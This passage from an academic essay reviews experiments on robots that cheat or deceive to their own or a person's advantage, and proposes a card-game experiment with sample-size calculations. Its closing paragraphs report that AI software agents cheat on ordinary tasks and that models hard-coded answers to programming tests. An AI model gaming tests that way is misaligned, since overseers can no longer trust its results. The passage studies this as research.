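They also write that deception meant to benefit the person has received little attention, though by their own classification six of the 16 studies include it, compared with eight in which the robot deceives for its own benefit. But in four of the six, the only deception was the robot expressing feelings or preferences. In experiments by Winkle and colleagues, for instance, a robot said it was pleased to meet people or claimed to share their taste in exercise, and these people did more repetitions than people with a neutral robot. In another study,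 by Moon, Choi and Kwak, a robot said "I am okay" in a sad voice, and the researchers measured donations for the robot, so it is hard to see how the person benefited.

Only two experiments, Shim and Arkin's and Vázquez and colleagues' study of a robot referee, had a robot misreport a result to someone else's advantage. Together they had 58 participants.

The review's rules for including studies leave out much of the research on cheating. Esposito and colleagues accepted only studies that explicitly called the robot's behaviour deceptive and questioned the people who were deceived. Ullman and colleagues' participants watched a robot cheat someone else. In the experiments by Litoiu and colleagues and Yasuda and colleagues, a robot cheated the participants themselves, but the papers described this as cheating or as breaking a social norm. The review includes none of these three experiments,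 but it does include the 2010 Yale experiment, whose robot changed its hand much as Yasuda and colleagues' robot did. The choice of words therefore probably affected which studies counted.

The review's selection of studies also affected how big the gap looks. It leaves out two experiments, one by Litoiu and colleagues and one on bribery by Sandoval and colleagues, in which a robot openly changed its hand so that the person would win. Adding them would give a fuller picture of cheating in the person's favour but would add little evidence about trust, because neither measured it.

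### What differs besides the beneficiary

The table compares the main experiments, starting with those in which the robot's side gained. Claure and colleagues' robot favoured some people over others without breaking a rule, and Kim and colleagues' robot only teased people.

| Experiment | Who gained | Did people notice? | At stake | Intention measured? | Trust measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
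| Short and colleagues | Robot | Yes | The game | Yes, from verbs | Honesty and fairness only |
| Yasuda and colleagues | Robot | Yes | The game | Yes, from written answers | Honesty and fairness only |
| Ullman and colleagues | Robot | Yes, as onlookers | Nothing | Yes, one rating | Yes |
| Dragan and colleagues | Robot | Yes | The game | Yes, asked directly | Yes |
| Sebo and colleagues | Robot | Yes | Game points | Only whether it lied | Yes |
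| Heimann Saadon and colleagues | Another robot | Mostly | Chocolate coins | Yes, from interviews | No |
| Litoiu and colleagues | Robot or player | Yes | The game | Perceived agency | No |
| Claure and colleagues | Rival robot or player | Yes | $1 a game | Yes, from explanations | Yes |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Player | 11 of 30 mentioned it | 50 cents a round | No | No |
| Vázquez and colleagues | Players who were losing | Often not | Grapes or carrots | Suspicion only | Honesty and reliability |
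| Shim and Arkin | Person | Not known | $5 or more | No | Trust in feedback only |
| Kim and colleagues | Person, as entertainment | Yes | An ice cream | No | Yes |
| Cruz and colleagues | Person learning or playing | Yes, from the story | Nothing | No | Acceptance only |
| Rosero and colleagues (2024) | Depends on the story | Yes, from the story | Nothing | No | Approval only |

In studies where the robot gains, the robot is usually an opponent that cheats in plain view, and the researchers ask people whether it meant to cheat. In studies where the person gains, the robot is more often a helper or a referee, and it either hides the deception or appears only in a written story. The researchers in these studies ask about trust or approval. Any of these differences could change how people react, even if people didn't care who benefited.

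Whether people notice the cheating matters most, because they can't feel deceived by a lie they don't notice. Noticing is also hard to separate from who benefits, because people have more reason to check a result when they lose than when they win. Nearly all of Yasuda and colleagues' players reacted visibly to the robot's first cheat, while only about a third of Sandoval and colleagues' bribed players mentioned in the questionnaire that the robot had let them win. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since a facial expression is easier to produce than a written comment, but the gap is large.

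Comparing only the people who noticed wouldn't solve the problem, because someone who spots an undeserved win may be unusually watchful or concerned about fairness, and so more critical of the robot than the average player. It would be better to make sure that everyone notices. Claure and colleagues managed this because their robot took sides openly. Participants rated which player had received more help on a scale from 1 (Shutter) to 5 (the participant). In the lopsided games, the favoured group averaged about 4.9 and the other group about 1.2.

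The robot's role also affects how people explain what it does. People expect an opponent to try to win, so a robot opponent that switches to a winning hand has an obvious motive. When a robot nods happily at a wrong answer in a memory task, its motive is not obvious, and it might simply have misheard. The tasks used to study helpful lies may therefore make people more likely to see those lies as faults.

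Shim and Arkin didn't ask participants whether they thought the robot had wrongly judged answers on purpose, so those who noticed a mistake but still trusted its feedback might have forgiven a kind lie or assumed that the robot couldn't hear well.

Few experiments measured both perceived intention and trust. The closest in the review are Dragan and colleagues' bottle game and a 2021 experiment by Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, in which 60 people rated a robot that took misleading paths. They found the robot more intelligent and entertaining but trusted it less. In both experiments the robot misled people to its own advantage, so neither can show whether it matters who benefits.

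The participants also differed in age, averaging 23 in Yasuda and colleagues' study and 69 in Shim and Arkin's. If older adults are more polite about robots, or less likely to suspect them, either tendency would look like tolerance for helpful lies.

### An experiment that would separate these factors

A card game could vary these factors one at a time. In each of 20 rounds, a robot and a player draw one card each, and the player earns 50 cents if theirs is higher. The rules forbid changing cards. In three rounds, the robot ends up with a different card from the one it drew, in one of six ways.

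| How the card changes | New card beats the player's | New card loses to the player's |
|---|---|---|
| Robot swaps it in plain view | Open cheat for the robot | Open cheat for the player |
| Robot swaps it behind a screen | Hidden cheat for the robot | Hidden cheat for the player |
| Robot's gripper jams, drops the card and picks up another | Fault that favours the robot | Fault that favours the player |

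Each player would see only one of these. Comparing the two open cheats would show whether it matters who benefits when everyone can see the cheating. The faults would show how much of the reaction comes from winning or losing the round alone. If players trusted the robot as little after a jammed gripper as after an open cheat for itself, its apparent dishonesty would explain little of their distrust. The incompetent robot in Khavas and colleagues' search game is a similar control.

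The experimenters would have to arrange the cards so that differences in winnings couldn't explain the results. If everyone would have won ten rounds without the robot's interference, players who lost three wins would finish with seven and those who gained three would finish with 13, a difference of $3. Instead, the experimenters could deal cards that would win 13 rounds for the players who will lose three and seven rounds for those who will gain three. Everyone would then finish with ten wins and $5, and the robot would have changed the same number of rounds for each player.

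This doesn't remove every difference. Players may be more upset by losing a win than pleased by gaining one, and the robot still gains when the player loses, as in rock-paper-scissors.

All the players would first describe the game in their own words, then say whether the robot had changed a card on purpose and, separately, whether its programmer had meant it to. They would also rate performance trust and moral trust. This is practical, because Frazier, McCurry and colleagues measured both kinds of trust and perceived agency in one experiment on robots that follow or resist social norms. A question about purpose could suggest cheating to players, so half of them should rate their trust before answering it.

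Players in the hidden groups would answer twice. At first, the two groups should trust the robot about equally, because they have earned the same money and seen nothing wrong. The experimenters would then show them a video of the robot changing its cards and ask again. The second answers would show whether people who learn about a helpful cheat afterwards judge it more harshly than people who saw it happen.

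### How many people it would take

Suppose that 60% of players think the robot acted on purpose when it openly cheats for itself, and 30% when it openly cheats for them. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is then

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

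Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level, 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.45 is the average of the two percentages.

Yasuda and colleagues had 20 people in each group. An experiment of that size would detect a difference between 60% and 30% slightly less than half the time. Even if the results matched those percentages exactly, with 12 of 20 players in one group and 6 of 20 in the other, the p value would be about .06. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the higher percentage would have to be about 73%. A non-significant result with groups of 20 is therefore poor evidence that the beneficiary doesn't matter.

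The same applies to trust ratings. With 42 people per group, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, but with 20 per group the difference would have to be about 0.9. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group, and a difference that small might still matter if robots told thousands of patients kind lies.

Testing whether the beneficiary matters more when the cheat is open takes even more people, because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. Suppose that 60% and 30% of players in the two open groups think the robot acted on purpose, as before, and that 45% in each hidden group think so after seeing the video. Detecting the gap between the open and hidden differences would take about 83 people per group. If the beneficiary also had an effect in the hidden groups, but half as large, it would take about 326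 per group, or some 1,300 people in the four cheating groups alone.

With 83 people in each of the six groups, the experiment would need 498 players. At half an hour each, the sessions would take about 250 hours with one robot. A laboratory could reasonably start with the two open cheats and the two faults, which would need 168 people at 42 per group. Several laboratories could then run the hidden cheats together.

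### Students, single sessions and scripted cheats

If researchers recruited as they usually do, we would still learn mainly about students from a larger experiment. The 2010 Yale experiment used university students, and Yasuda and colleagues recruited around the same university. Esposito and colleagues warn that university settings may favour people who know more about technology. These people might be more likely to blame a camera, because they know how often cameras misread things, or to suspect a trick, because they know that laboratories stage them. It isn't clear which tendency would be stronger.

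Most of these experiments also lasted a single session, although opinions of a robot can change quickly. Claure and colleagues asked people to rate the fairness of the robot's help at several points in a two-minute game. When the robot helped only one player in the second minute, the average rating fell from 3.28 to 1.82 out of 5. Changes over weeks could be larger, and opinions might improve or worsen. Repeated false wins would make it harder to believe that the robot was faulty, while a patient might come to value a robot's encouragement even after realising that it always says "well done".

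People may learn from repeated deception. In a study of 51 people by Dragan and colleagues, a robot's exaggerated feints fooled participants less over repeated encounters, while a strategy that mixed honest and misleading movements kept them uncertain. Van Maris and colleagues followed 14 older adults over time, but their robot displayed emotions and did not cheat.

In all the experiments with real robots, a person decided in advance how the robot would cheat or mislead. This is useful because everyone in a group gets the same treatment. But researchers studying reactions to cheating choose cheats that people will notice, while a robot that learned to cheat for a reward would tend to repeat whatever worked. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, that meant misleading its partner mostly when the cards wouldn't reveal the deception. Openly changing a losing hand may be the kind of cheating a learning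 robot is least likely to adopt. Esposito and colleagues' review couldn't cover learned cheating because they included only deception that someone had deliberately programmed.

Software agents already cheat without a script. In tests for Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), they cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the AI model. The UK's AI Security Institute also describes models that hard-coded answers to programming tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this cheating without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. A player who says of a scripted robot that "the programmer did it on purpose" is right, but that answer would usually be wrong if the robot had learned to cheat by itself. Experiments with scripted robots can't show whether people would then blame the robot or call the cheating a fault.
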